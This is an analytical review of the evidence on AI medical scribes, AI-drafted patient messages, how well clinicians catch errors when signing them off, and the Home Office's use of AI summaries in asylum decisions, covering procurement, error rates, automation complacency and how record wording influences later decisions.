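Supply Ontario gave accuracy 20 of the 530 points in its scoring, or about 4%, and a presence in Ontario 159 points, or 30%. It set no minimum for accuracy and required 371 points overall, so a company could have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval. The approved companies averaged 12 out of 20. Nobody watched the companies produce their notes, so a company could have run a recording several times and sent in the best result, although each one signed a statement that it hadn't edited its notes.

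These numbers are cause for alarm about the purchasing, but they are weak evidence of how often AI scribes make mistakes. "Twelve of 20" is a count of products, and each product wrote only two notes. All the products were given the same recordings, so one badly pronounced drug name could account for most of the twelve.

Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations. It refused to give accuracy more weight, saying the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together were already adequate. This is a weak defence, because bidders only had to declare that they met the mandatory requirements.

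In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, objects that the audit tested scribes from 2024 and that better AI has appeared since. He says that everyone in the industry knew those scribes made things up, that "they probably still do", and that every serious user expects a clinician to review the notes. His point about the age of the scribes is fair. His point about review is less reassuring than he intends, because the Auditor General of Ontario found that doctors didn't have to confirm in the software that they had checked a note.

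A more favourable assessment, also from Ontario, is *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested six scribes on four simulated visits, as part of a project funded by the provincial health ministry. They rated the scribes' notes poor, good or excellent by comparing them with physicians' notes. Every scribe's notes received ratings of good to excellent, but no scribe was consistently free of errors. This is compatible with the audit, because a note can be well organised, thorough and easy to read and still name the wrong drug.

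### Errors that patients found

Healthwatch England has warned that AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes several cases. In one, a patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of the nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had demyelination.

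This omission was a single word, which shows why counting errors is a poor guide to harm. A note could leave out ten minutes of talk about a holiday without consequence. Another scribe replaced a drug with a similarly named one, and another left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. In a further case, a note wrongly recorded that a doctor told the patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

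These cases confirm that the kinds of mistakes researchers found in simulated visits also reach real patients, and they show that clinicians missed some errors. They can't show how common such errors are, and measuring how often clinicians miss them would require a different kind of study.

### Are notes written by people any better?

Clinicians also forget things, mishear, and write down examinations they didn't do. An error rate for AI scribes means little without the error rate for the notes they replace, and Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes for comparison.

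In the best comparison so far, people wrote better notes than AI scribes. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), researchers from the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes for accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and other qualities without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest for a patient with back pain, where people averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist.

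The recordings were deliberately difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the five visits had speakers with accents, one had background noise, and in one both speakers wore masks. If each problem affected a different recording, four of the five visits had one. Real clinics have these problems too, but probably not that often. The human note-writers also had an advantage, since they could concentrate on the note instead of running the consultation. A GP with another patient waiting would probably do worse.

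The scoring system has also been unreliable in the past. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note had almost no correlation. Averaging several raters' scores helps, and a gap of more than 23 points is unlikely to be noise, but smaller gaps are less certain. The scores also measure the quality of the whole note, so a scribe could lose many points for rambling without making a dangerous mistake.

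A scribe company found fabrications in 31% of its product's notes and in 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits, according to Fox and colleagues. The company had no obvious reason to make its own product look worse, but the 20% is surprisingly high and suggests a broad definition of fabrication. It may, for instance, have included things physicians knew about the patient that nobody said aloud.

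On this evidence, a note written by a careful person with enough time is still better than an unedited AI draft. But a hospital can't tell from this whether its notes will get worse with a scribe, because it would be replacing notes that clinicians write in a hurry with drafts that the same clinicians have had the chance to correct. One patient told Healthwatch England that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones, but nobody has yet measured how often that happens.

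### Do newer models make fewer mistakes?

Falk is probably right that scribes are improving, but the published audits can't confirm it because none of them repeated the same test on successive versions of a scribe. The omission rates from California in 2024 and from Fox and colleagues in 2026 are similar, but this isn't evidence that scribes haven't improved, because the methods, visits and products all differed. The 2026 audit does show that some current products still substituted drugs and invented findings, the same errors found in Ontario's tests.

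Suppliers can fix some problems quickly. Clinicians in the Permanente medical group gave a scribe an average of 4.35 out of 5 across 1,252 ratings, with thoroughness the weakest area. Permanente Medicine says that the supplier rapidly improved the scribe in response. Some fixes may not need a better model. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, the large group of missing diagnoses all came from Scribe A and appeared in both of its note formats, which suggests that the company could solve the problem by changing the formats.

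A better language model can't recover what the microphone never picked up, though it could be trained to mark the gap instead of filling it. Better equipment may help more with some omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Menz and colleagues (2026) that tested scribes on simulated conversations about patients' medicines. Adding video removed almost all the omissions that occurred with sound alone. But patients may like a camera in the consulting room even less than a microphone.

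Tracking whether AI scribes improve will require using the same reviewers each time. An earlier version of the audit by Fox and colleagues, with older AI reviewers and fewer notes, accepted 37% of alleged errors, compared with 10% in the final version. That drop could be mistaken for a large improvement in the scribes, but the reviewing had changed too. The final audit cost only about $530 in AI fees, so a hospital could afford to repeat it after each major update. However, Fox and colleagues calculate that even 115 notes are too few to distinguish two products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points.

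## Does the person who signs catch the errors?

The error rates so far are for drafts, and the case for calling this work low-stakes depends heavily on clinicians correcting the errors before they sign. Clinicians do catch errors, but not reliably enough to support that case. In the most direct test so far, doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors researchers had planted.

### Four bad drafts out of eighteen

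Biro and colleagues published that test in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician worked through a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages, editing an AI-drafted reply to each before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

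Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four drafts. One got a drug's name wrong, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a diabetes complication that can quickly become fatal.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only five caught the ketoacidosis. One physician caught all four errors. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. So at least four physicians per draft edited it but left the error in, which means a hospital can't assume that physicians have fixed the errors in the drafts they edit.

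Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, 75% said they were safe to use and 70% said they were accurate. These opinions had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts were fine. But the same physicians had just missed most of the errors, so hospitals should be cautious about using staff satisfaction as evidence that a tool is safe.

The sample was only twenty doctors in one region, and none of them knew the patients or faced consequences for a mistake. They might have done better if they had known the child, or worse with forty other messages waiting. All the doctors had AI drafts, so the test can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply.

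### Replies that take after the draft

Even a draft with no errors can change what a doctor says. Mass General Brigham describes an experiment in which six radiation oncologists answered questions from 100 invented cancer patients. The doctors then edited GPT-4's draft replies to the same questions, without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the doctors' own replies.

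Some of this is an improvement. The doctors often kept GPT-4's explanations for patients, presumably because they thought them useful. But the drafts were less direct about what the patient should do, and the doctors judged that 7.1% of them could put a patient at risk if sent unedited, usually because they didn't tell the patient to get medical help immediately. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds that the doctors' replies became more consistent with AI assistance. That is good if the draft is right, but it also means several doctors could repeat the same mistake.

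In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) had language models draft replies to messages that clinicians had already answered without AI. They then used software to estimate how much a clinician would need to add and delete to turn each draft into the clinician's reply. On a set of 100 partly synthetic messages, the best models would have saved clinicians about a quarter of the work, and a reply by another clinician, used as a draft, would have saved 24%. If two competent clinicians differ that much, a lot of editing must be a matter of preference.

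Nobody edited a draft in this study, so it doesn't show how long editing takes. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* warns that doctors may spend longer fixing a reply than they would have spent writing it, but the researchers haven't yet measured this. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, guesses that a draft helps much only if less than 30% of its content needs changing.

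More worryingly, only 2% of drafts from three small language models with no special instructions included questions about the patient's symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. Medical assessments appeared in 89% of the drafts and 34% of the clinicians' replies. Drafts from larger models may well include more questions. When a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote in about constant nausea, the AI's draft said the drug might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

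That physician wrote the reply from scratch. A physician who started from the draft would have to think of pregnancy while reading a plausible paragraph about diet. The experiment with the oncologists suggests that clinicians often stop editing well before a draft matches what they would have written themselves, although Seegmiller and colleagues assume that they keep editing until it does.

### What clinicians do with drafts at work

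In real inboxes, clinicians don't use most of the replies that AI drafts for them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) tracked 75 health care professionals in New York through the record system's logs for most of a year and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. Better instructions to the software raised that share from 12% to 20%. The professionals answered messages 6.76% faster, though with slightly more clicking.

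Other live pilots had similar results. Hu and colleagues describe one in which clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts overall and sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always needed to edit drafts before sending them.

This is the best evidence in favour of sign-off, and it looks much better than the 35% to 45% in the planted-error test. Clinicians with a real inbox can discard a bad draft, whereas Biro and colleagues asked their physicians to review every one. But the logs don't record why a clinician rejected a draft. The New York physicians preferred short drafts, so they may have discarded some that were accurate but long and kept some that were short but wrong. These pilots also used models from 2023 and 2024. As drafts improve, clinicians will probably use more of them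 and may check them less.

Clinicians seem to edit scribes' notes more lightly. In the California pilot, Taylor and colleagues obtained editing figures for 960 notes. The physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. One physician changed 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) also found that specialty does not fully explain why some clinicians edit more than others. A patient's protection against a wrong note may therefore depend a good deal on which doctor signs it.

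When a note has no edits, the doctor may have read it and found nothing to change, or may never have used it. For this reason, *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, a European study, left out 138,196 notes with no recorded edits. Clinicians had probably filed some of those notes unchanged, abandoned others, and corrected others later in the hospital's record system, where the researchers couldn't see the changes.

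Clinicians also vary in what they change. In the language study, they mostly cut, merged and reworded text. Emergency doctors in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* added a median of 50 words per note and deleted none. The additions suggest that they noticed gaps, though some of the new text may have been examination findings that nobody had said aloud. The lack of deletions could mean that the scribe invented very little or that the doctors didn't spot what it invented. More encouragingly, *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians edit most heavily in the assessment and plan, where an error is most likely to affect treatment.

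But heavy editing doesn't guarantee a better note. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes simulated consultations in which an AI system interviewed patients and primary care physicians reviewed its notes. The physicians edited often, mainly to shorten. An independent panel compared the edited and unedited notes and found no significant improvement in the quality of care, including whether the suggested diagnoses and treatment plans were appropriate. The notes may already have been good, and edits made to shorten a note aren't meant to improve the diagnosis.

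### Editing after a year of use

If clinicians relax as they get used to an AI scribe, they should edit less over time. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) examined this among 1,868 physicians at an American academic health network that uses Abridge's scribe. The physicians kept the AI's note in only about 29% of cases, but they left 80% to 90% of the text unchanged in the notes they kept. The share left unchanged hardly changes over the months on a simple graph.

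A statistical model that compares each physician with their own first month gives a different result. It estimates that the share of text accepted without editing rose by 4.0 percentage points after two to five months and by 10.8 points after six to twelve. The size of the rise is hard to believe. The estimate for primary care physicians is 30.5 points, but they accepted 80% to 85% of the text from the start, so a rise that large would take them past 100%. The estimate must reflect something besides a simple change in editing, though the share may still have risen.

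Aslim and colleagues suggest that physicians learn to work with the scribe. Their recordings got longer as they gained experience, which may have given the software more information and led to better notes. The mix of physicians and visits may also have changed, or physicians may have stopped reading the notes as closely. The data can't distinguish these explanations because nobody checked whether the text physicians accepted was correct.

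### Why errors get through

Human review can work well. O'Kane and colleagues cite research on notes made with speech recognition, in which review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But dictated notes are easier to check than notes from a language model. The doctor composed the sentences and knows what they should say, and a misheard word often produces nonsense, which language models rarely write.

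Omissions are particularly hard to catch because they leave nothing on the page that looks wrong. To notice that Mrs Ellis's breathlessness is missing, the GP has to remember it independently of the note. Even people looking for omissions with the source in front of them miss many. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to compare medical summaries with the original documents and highlight anything important that was missing. Without help, they found half of the omissions and spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each review, which is time few GPs have to check a note.

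A GP checking a scribe's note often relies on memory, which fades over the day. In the California pilot, a quarter of the physicians' assessments came more than 21 hours after the visit. By then a GP may have seen a dozen other patients, several with sore knees. Abridge's scribe lets a doctor select any sentence in the note and see the part of the transcript it came from. This should make fabrications easier to spot, but it can't help with omissions, because omitted information has no sentence in the note to select.

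Fluent writing may also make people less suspicious. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly. The evidence that people defer to a machine's advice in general is much better. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

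Doctors proofreading a note should have an advantage over radiologists reading a mammogram, because they remember the visit the note describes. But the radiologists could have checked every suggestion against the image in front of them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A signed-off note is quite hard to verify if checking it means replaying a nine-minute recording.

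In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on pilots and other people who supervise machines, and concluded that complacency sets in when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it. A doctor who signs notes between patients works under those conditions.

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for tools, a task similar to luggage screening. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Biro and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own results, since most of the drafts their physicians read were fine. Wachter's worry about scribes, also raised in a Medical Economics commentary (2026), is that doctors would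 stay alert with one that was wrong half the time but would skim more with one that is right 95% of the time.

### Fewer errors can survive a weaker review

A more accurate tool isn't necessarily more dangerous. The risk to patients depends on how many errors remain after review, which is the number of wrong drafts multiplied by the share the reviewer misses. The figures in this table are invented, and each row assumes 1,000 drafts.

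| Drafts that are wrong | Errors the reviewer catches | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 2% | 30% | 6 | 14 |
| 8% | 30% | 24 | 56 |
| 10% | 6% | 6 | 94 |

In the second row the reviewer is half as good at catching errors, but far fewer get through because the tool makes only a fifth as many. Even if the reviewer stopped reading, 20 errors would be left, half as many as in the first row. So evidence that doctors become complacent is not enough to show that patients are worse off.

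But the tool has to improve a lot to make up for a large drop in vigilance. If the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, the share of wrong drafts has to fall from 10% to below about 5.7% before patients benefit. In the third row, the tool gets slightly better but the reviewer gets much worse, and the records end up with 16 more errors than before.

The reviewer corrects six errors in both the second and fourth rows. If a hospital manager sees corrections fall from 60 to six, the new version of the software may be excellent, or the doctors may have stopped reading the drafts. The first case leaves 14 errors and the second leaves 94, but the manager can't tell them apart from editing logs alone. The hospital would need to know how many drafts were wrong to begin with, or plant some errors and count how many the doctors correct.

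The severity of the errors matters too. Fourteen missed blood clots would be much worse than forty misspelled names, and reviewers don't necessarily catch the dangerous errors first. In Biro and colleagues' study, only a quarter of the physicians noticed the child with ketoacidosis.

### Showing reviewers where to look

Telling doctors to be careful is easy but probably not enough, because practice does little to protect experts from complacency. Adding explanations to the software's recommendations doesn't reliably help either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites recent evidence that explanations sometimes increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation.

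Some suppliers have a second AI system check the draft before the doctor sees it. Abridge's checker looks for statements that the transcript doesn't support and rewrites or removes them. In the company's own tests, it detected 97% of fabrications, compared with 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. If it does nearly as well in practice, fewer errors should reach the record. But doctors would also find it harder to stay alert for the remaining fabrications, because they would see them less often.

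Bedi and colleagues developed CARE to help reviewers catch errors in a draft summary, without changing the draft itself. A language model scores every sentence in the source for how important it is and whether the summary covers it. CARE then highlights the sentences that seem important and missing from the summary. The researchers set the cut-offs using documents with known omissions, so that on average CARE should fail to highlight no more than 15% of omissions. It separately flags sentences in the summary that the source doesn't support.

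The three clinicians carried out 75 reviews, 37 of them with CARE. With CARE, the share of omissions that either the clinician or the software highlighted rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and reviews took no longer. The 79.0% includes every omission CARE highlighted, whether or not the clinician did anything about it. The share that clinicians found themselves rose only to 60.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. They found some omissions that CARE had missed, so they weren't simply following the highlights.

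The finished summaries don't seem to have been any better with CARE. In an automated check, clinicians reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without it, and they edited invented sentences about as often when the software flagged them as when it didn't. The study had only three readers, so it could easily have missed a real benefit, and an AI model decided what counted as an omission. Even so, flagging an error may not be enough to get a busy person to fix it.

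The highlights also become less useful as the source gets longer. To meet its target, CARE had to highlight 29% of the sentences in clinic conversations and 62% in records of hospital stays. A doctor who reads 62% of the original saves little time by using the summary.

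## Does what is written in a record change later decisions?

An error that remains after sign-off matters only if a later reader acts on it. Most of the research on this predates AI scribes, and much of it supports the critics. Mistakes can stay in a record for years, and doctors seem to treat patients differently depending on a few words someone else wrote. The evidence that AI-written text has the same influence is much weaker.

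### Mistakes that stay in the record

Patients are well placed to find mistakes in their notes because they were at the appointment. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) surveyed patients at three American health systems that let them read their notes online. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year, 21.1% had found what they thought was a mistake, not counting typing errors. Of those who had found one, 42.3% considered their worst mistake serious, or about one in eleven of all these readers.

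The survey ran in 2017, before current AI scribes existed, so the notes that scribes now replace already had plenty of mistakes. But the 21.1% is a share of patients, not notes, so it can't be compared with the audit's finding of errors in one in three AI-drafted notes. The share who found mistakes rose with the number of notes read, from 9.9% of patients who had read one note to 27% of those who had read at least four.

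The true rate could be higher or lower. Only 21.7% of the invited patients replied, and people with a complaint may have been more likely to reply. Nobody compared the reports with the records, and some of the "mistakes" may be disagreements. But patients who worked in health care found mistakes more often than other patients (30.9% against 19.4%), so the others probably overlook some. Rates in other surveys vary widely. *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* found that 17.8% of 445 patients had noticed errors in their records. In *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, a Swedish survey, half of the 3,131 patients who had received mental health care reported an error.

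Bell and colleagues classified 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. The largest groups concerned diagnoses (27.5%), medical history (23.9%) and medications or allergies (14.0%). In 6.5% of cases, patients reported notes about the wrong person. Some patients also said their notes recorded physical examinations that never took place. Fox and colleagues later found the same fault in AI notes of telephone calls.

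Some patients described the consequences of mistakes in their records. One had a physiotherapy referral for the wrong body part, which led to two more visits and a long delay in treatment. Another learned that a wrong body mass index had ruled out a place on a transplant list. A third patient's doctor had read only the summary of a pathology report. The summary listed two cancerous lymph nodes, but the full report listed three, which changed the treatment. This last case didn't involve AI, but it closely resembles what critics of AI summaries fear. These accounts show how a mistake in a record can affect someone's care, but not how often it does, because the researchers didn't check what happened to the patients.

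Mistakes persist partly because clinicians reuse old notes when writing new ones. Bell and colleagues describe overworked clinicians who import wrong medication lists or paste in older parts of the record. One patient had complained of difficulty breathing for more than three months, yet found that the notes from every visit described their breathing as normal. Another had been sober for six years, but new doctors who read the record assumed the patient drank. The survey gives no separate rate for copied text, so these examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

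Correcting a mistake in a record can be hard. One patient needed months to change wrong information about whether surgery was an option, and others never got a reply. In the Swedish survey, about four in ten patients who had found an error or omission did nothing about it. Patients may be more willing to report mistakes when it is easy. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* analysed 1,655 comments that patients had added to their records, and in 35.7% of them the patient pointed out an error, a gap or a disagreement, such as a record that named the right foot instead of the left.

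An AI scribe could make copied mistakes more or less common. If it writes only from today's conversation, it has no old note to copy. But some products also use earlier entries in the record, and they could repeat an old mistake in new words. A doctor may recognise a pasted paragraph as old text and distrust it, but a reworded one looks like something the patient said that morning. We can still only guess which happens more often.

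### One line from a triage nurse

The best large study of how a record affects decisions is about a single line of text. Heart failure and pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill, both make people breathless, so a doctor who attributes a patient's breathlessness to heart failure may not look for a clot.

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined 108,019 emergency department visits by heart failure patients who came in short of breath. The visits took place at 104 US veterans' facilities between 2011 and 2018. Before a doctor saw each patient, a triage nurse typed a short reason for the visit. In 4.1% of visits the nurse mentioned heart failure, for example "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure). In the rest, the nurse described the breathlessness without mentioning heart failure.

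The researchers then compared what the doctors did. These figures adjust for differences between the two groups of patients.

| | Heart failure in the triage line | No mention of it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time until that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Patients given a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
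| Clot diagnosed within 30 days, including in the emergency department | 1.2% | 1.1% |

When the nurse's line mentioned heart failure, doctors tested about a third fewer patients for a clot. Yet by 30 days, clots had turned up about equally often in both groups, which suggests that doctors found some clots later when the line mentioned heart failure. Ly and colleagues conclude that the doctors may have anchored on the line, meaning they fixed on the first piece of information and adjusted too little afterwards.

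The study's weakness is that nurses didn't choose their words at random. Patients whose triage line mentioned heart failure had lived with it longer, had been admitted to hospital for it more often and had fewer signs of a clot. Ly and colleagues adjusted for these differences and compared visits to the same doctor, so a few unusually cautious doctors can't explain the result. But a nurse can notice swollen legs, or remember a patient who comes in with heart failure every few months, and the database contains neither. A patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart again" will also probably tell the doctor the same, in which case the words on the screen may have made no difference.

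If the nurses had been picking out patients at lower risk, those patients should have had fewer clots, but the 30-day figures suggest they didn't. This is a good argument, though the numbers are too small for it to be conclusive. The margin of error runs from 0.23 percentage points fewer clots to 0.36 points more, so clots could have been about a fifth rarer in the group whose line mentioned heart failure. That would justify some of the drop in testing, but probably not a drop of a third.

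The finding of a delay in diagnosis also depends on very few patients. About 4,400 visits had heart failure in the line, and before adjustment the rate of clots diagnosed in the emergency department was 0.05%, or about two patients. At the other group's rate, ten or eleven patients would have been diagnosed there.

The study also doesn't show that anyone was harmed, because Ly and colleagues don't know whether the later diagnoses led to worse outcomes. They think anchoring probably accounts for only a small part of delayed diagnosis. Some of the missing tests would also have been wasted, since fewer than one in fifty tests for a clot across the whole sample led to a diagnosis in the emergency department.

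Even with these limits, the result matters for AI drafts because the triage line was true. All of these patients had heart failure. An audit that counts omissions and fabrications would find nothing wrong with the line, so error rates alone can't measure how much a note influences its readers. Ly and colleagues suggest that doctors might anchor less if the line described general signs and symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis. An AI scribe that records "a bit of wear and tear" as a code for osteoarthritis replaces a general description with a specific diagnosis.

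### The same patient in different words

An experiment can avoid the problem of what the nurse knew, because researchers decide at random who reads which words. In 2018, a team at a large American teaching hospital published an experiment in which 413 medical students and residents (qualified doctors still in training) each read one of two notes about an invented patient. He was a 28-year-old man who had come to the emergency department in severe pain from sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder.

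Both notes contained the same medical facts, but one used neutral language and the other used language the team had taken from real records at the same hospital. In the neutral note, the man was "not tolerating" his oxygen mask, while in the other he "refuses" it. The second note also used "narcotic" instead of "opioid" and mentioned that he had been hanging out with friends outside McDonald's, which had no bearing on his treatment.

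Readers of the second note had a lower opinion of the patient. Their average score was 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, compared with 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. The residents also chose his pain treatment. Although he was in the same amount of pain in both notes, those who had read the second note treated him less aggressively, scoring 4.7 on a scale from 2 to 7 instead of 5.3, a modest difference in dose and timing.

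Because the notes were assigned at random, the wording almost certainly caused the difference. It is less clear how much this happens in practice, because the second note had about 20 changes, more than most real notes would contain, and the residents chose from a few set options for a fictional patient. Noticing loaded language evidently doesn't stop it from influencing readers, since more than half of those who read the second note thought its author had a negative attitude to the patient, and many could point to the phrases responsible when the researchers asked.

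*Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found such wording in one in 40 hospital admission notes, and more often in notes about Black patients than in notes about white patients. The researchers used a limited list of words and phrases, so the real figure is probably higher. There is less evidence that this language damages health. *Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes* describes it only as one of several "potential pathways" from stigma to harm.

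AI scribes might reduce this problem, since their drafts don't depend on whether the doctor was tired or annoyed. But they could also add to it, for example by writing that Mrs Ellis "takes her medication irregularly". That wording makes her sound careless, much as the experiment's second note put responsibility on the patient.

### When AI writes the case

Nurses and doctors wrote the text in all the research so far. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI-written versions of a case change what readers recommend.

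The researchers took 100 written cases, or vignettes, from medical exam questions and dermatology collections. For each one, GPT-4 played both doctor and patient. The "doctor" asked one short question at a time, and the "patient" answered in a single sentence using only facts from the original case. GPT-4 then rewrote the patient's answers as a third-person account, which the researchers call a summary.

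Human readers then answered yes or no to whether the patient in each case could manage at home, should come in to be seen, and needed a test, a referral or other medical resource. Three people read each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same case. Readers given a summary were over 30% more likely to recommend managing at home than readers given the original, and about 20% less likely to recommend tests and other resources. They also agreed with one another less. When AI models answered the same questions, their recommendations hardly changed between versions.

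This is the most direct evidence that AI-written text can change decisions, but it has several problems. The readers were 36 medical students, although the paper often calls them clinicians. Students may rely more on the text because they have less experience to check it against. Experienced doctors might ask what was missing, or they might skim and do worse.

The summaries also differed from those a scribe or a chart-summary tool produces. The "patient" revealed only what the "doctor" asked about, so details could be lost during the interview, before GPT-4 summarised anything. Examination findings and test results were probably the most likely to be lost, since patients often don't know them. A student who recommended fewer tests may have been responding sensibly to a case that now looked milder. If so, an omission changed the decision, which still supports the critics' general point. But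 the experiment can't show whether summarising caused the omission, or whether a person's summary of the same conversation would have been any better.

The study also can't show that the decisions got worse, because Gourabathina and colleagues didn't try to establish the right answer for each case. Some of the tests that readers of the originals wanted may have been unnecessary. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might generate better questions and keep more of the answers.

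The nearest experiment with practising clinicians tested AI recommendations rather than summaries. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, proposed a plan and then used an AI system that gave recommendations. Doctors know that a recommendation is advice they can question, but a summary looks like a plain account of the facts, so they may not think to question it. The trial therefore can't settle how practising doctors respond to AI summaries. The obvious experiment would give them the same real records with and without an AI summary, but nobody seems to have published one.

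### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, has tested AI summaries with the caseworkers who decide asylum claims. A caseworker decides whether the claimant would be in danger if sent home. The transcript of the claimant's interview can be 50 pages or longer, and the Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to summarise it.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024. Sixty caseworkers used the summaries in the first and 45 in the second, with 15 in each comparison group. Those with a summary got through the transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. The Home Office then ran its usual quality check on a sample of decisions from both groups. A similar share passed in each, and the Home Office concluded that the tool hadn't affected the quality of decisions.

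That conclusion is much stronger than the evidence for it. Specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had information missing, so the pilot tested the effect of summaries that had already been checked. The evaluation doesn't report how many decisions went through the quality check, and only 95 cases in the comparison group were logged. The quality check could also miss a change in decisions, because two caseworkers could read the same transcript, reach opposite decisions about whether to believe the claimant, and both write reasons good enough to pass.

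The Home Office also interviewed 11 users, and none of them felt the summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people are often unaware of such influences. An emergency doctor who orders fewer clot tests after reading "CHF" probably wouldn't attribute that to what the nurse wrote. Of the 26 users who answered a survey after the first pilot, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information.

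All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026, and specialists no longer check every summary first. Most of what is known about its performance since then comes from Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which reports on a six-month investigation that used parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests. Open Rights Group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so it is not neutral, but the figures on failed summaries come from the Home Office.

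According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed. The specialists checked 56 summaries a second time, and 30 of those failed. Counting only those 30 as failures gives a rate of 15%, which is the safer figure and still well above the pilot's 9%. But the comparison with the pilot is rough, because the specialists may have marked the live summaries more strictly, and it isn't clear how they chose the 203.

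The marking system may also miss the most important kind of error, the omission of a key fact. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's explanation that a summary fails if it isn't useful for understanding the case or if it scores badly for factual consistency. Specialists separately score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score there isn't enough to fail it. A specialist could still decide that a summary with a large gap was useless. But a smooth, accurate summary that left out the one incident on which a claim depended might pass.

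Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. The real share could be higher, because the estimate assumes one summary for each of about 70,000 cases, and the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many the tool produced. Even if the share were ten times higher, nearly all summaries would reach a caseworker without a specialist checking them.

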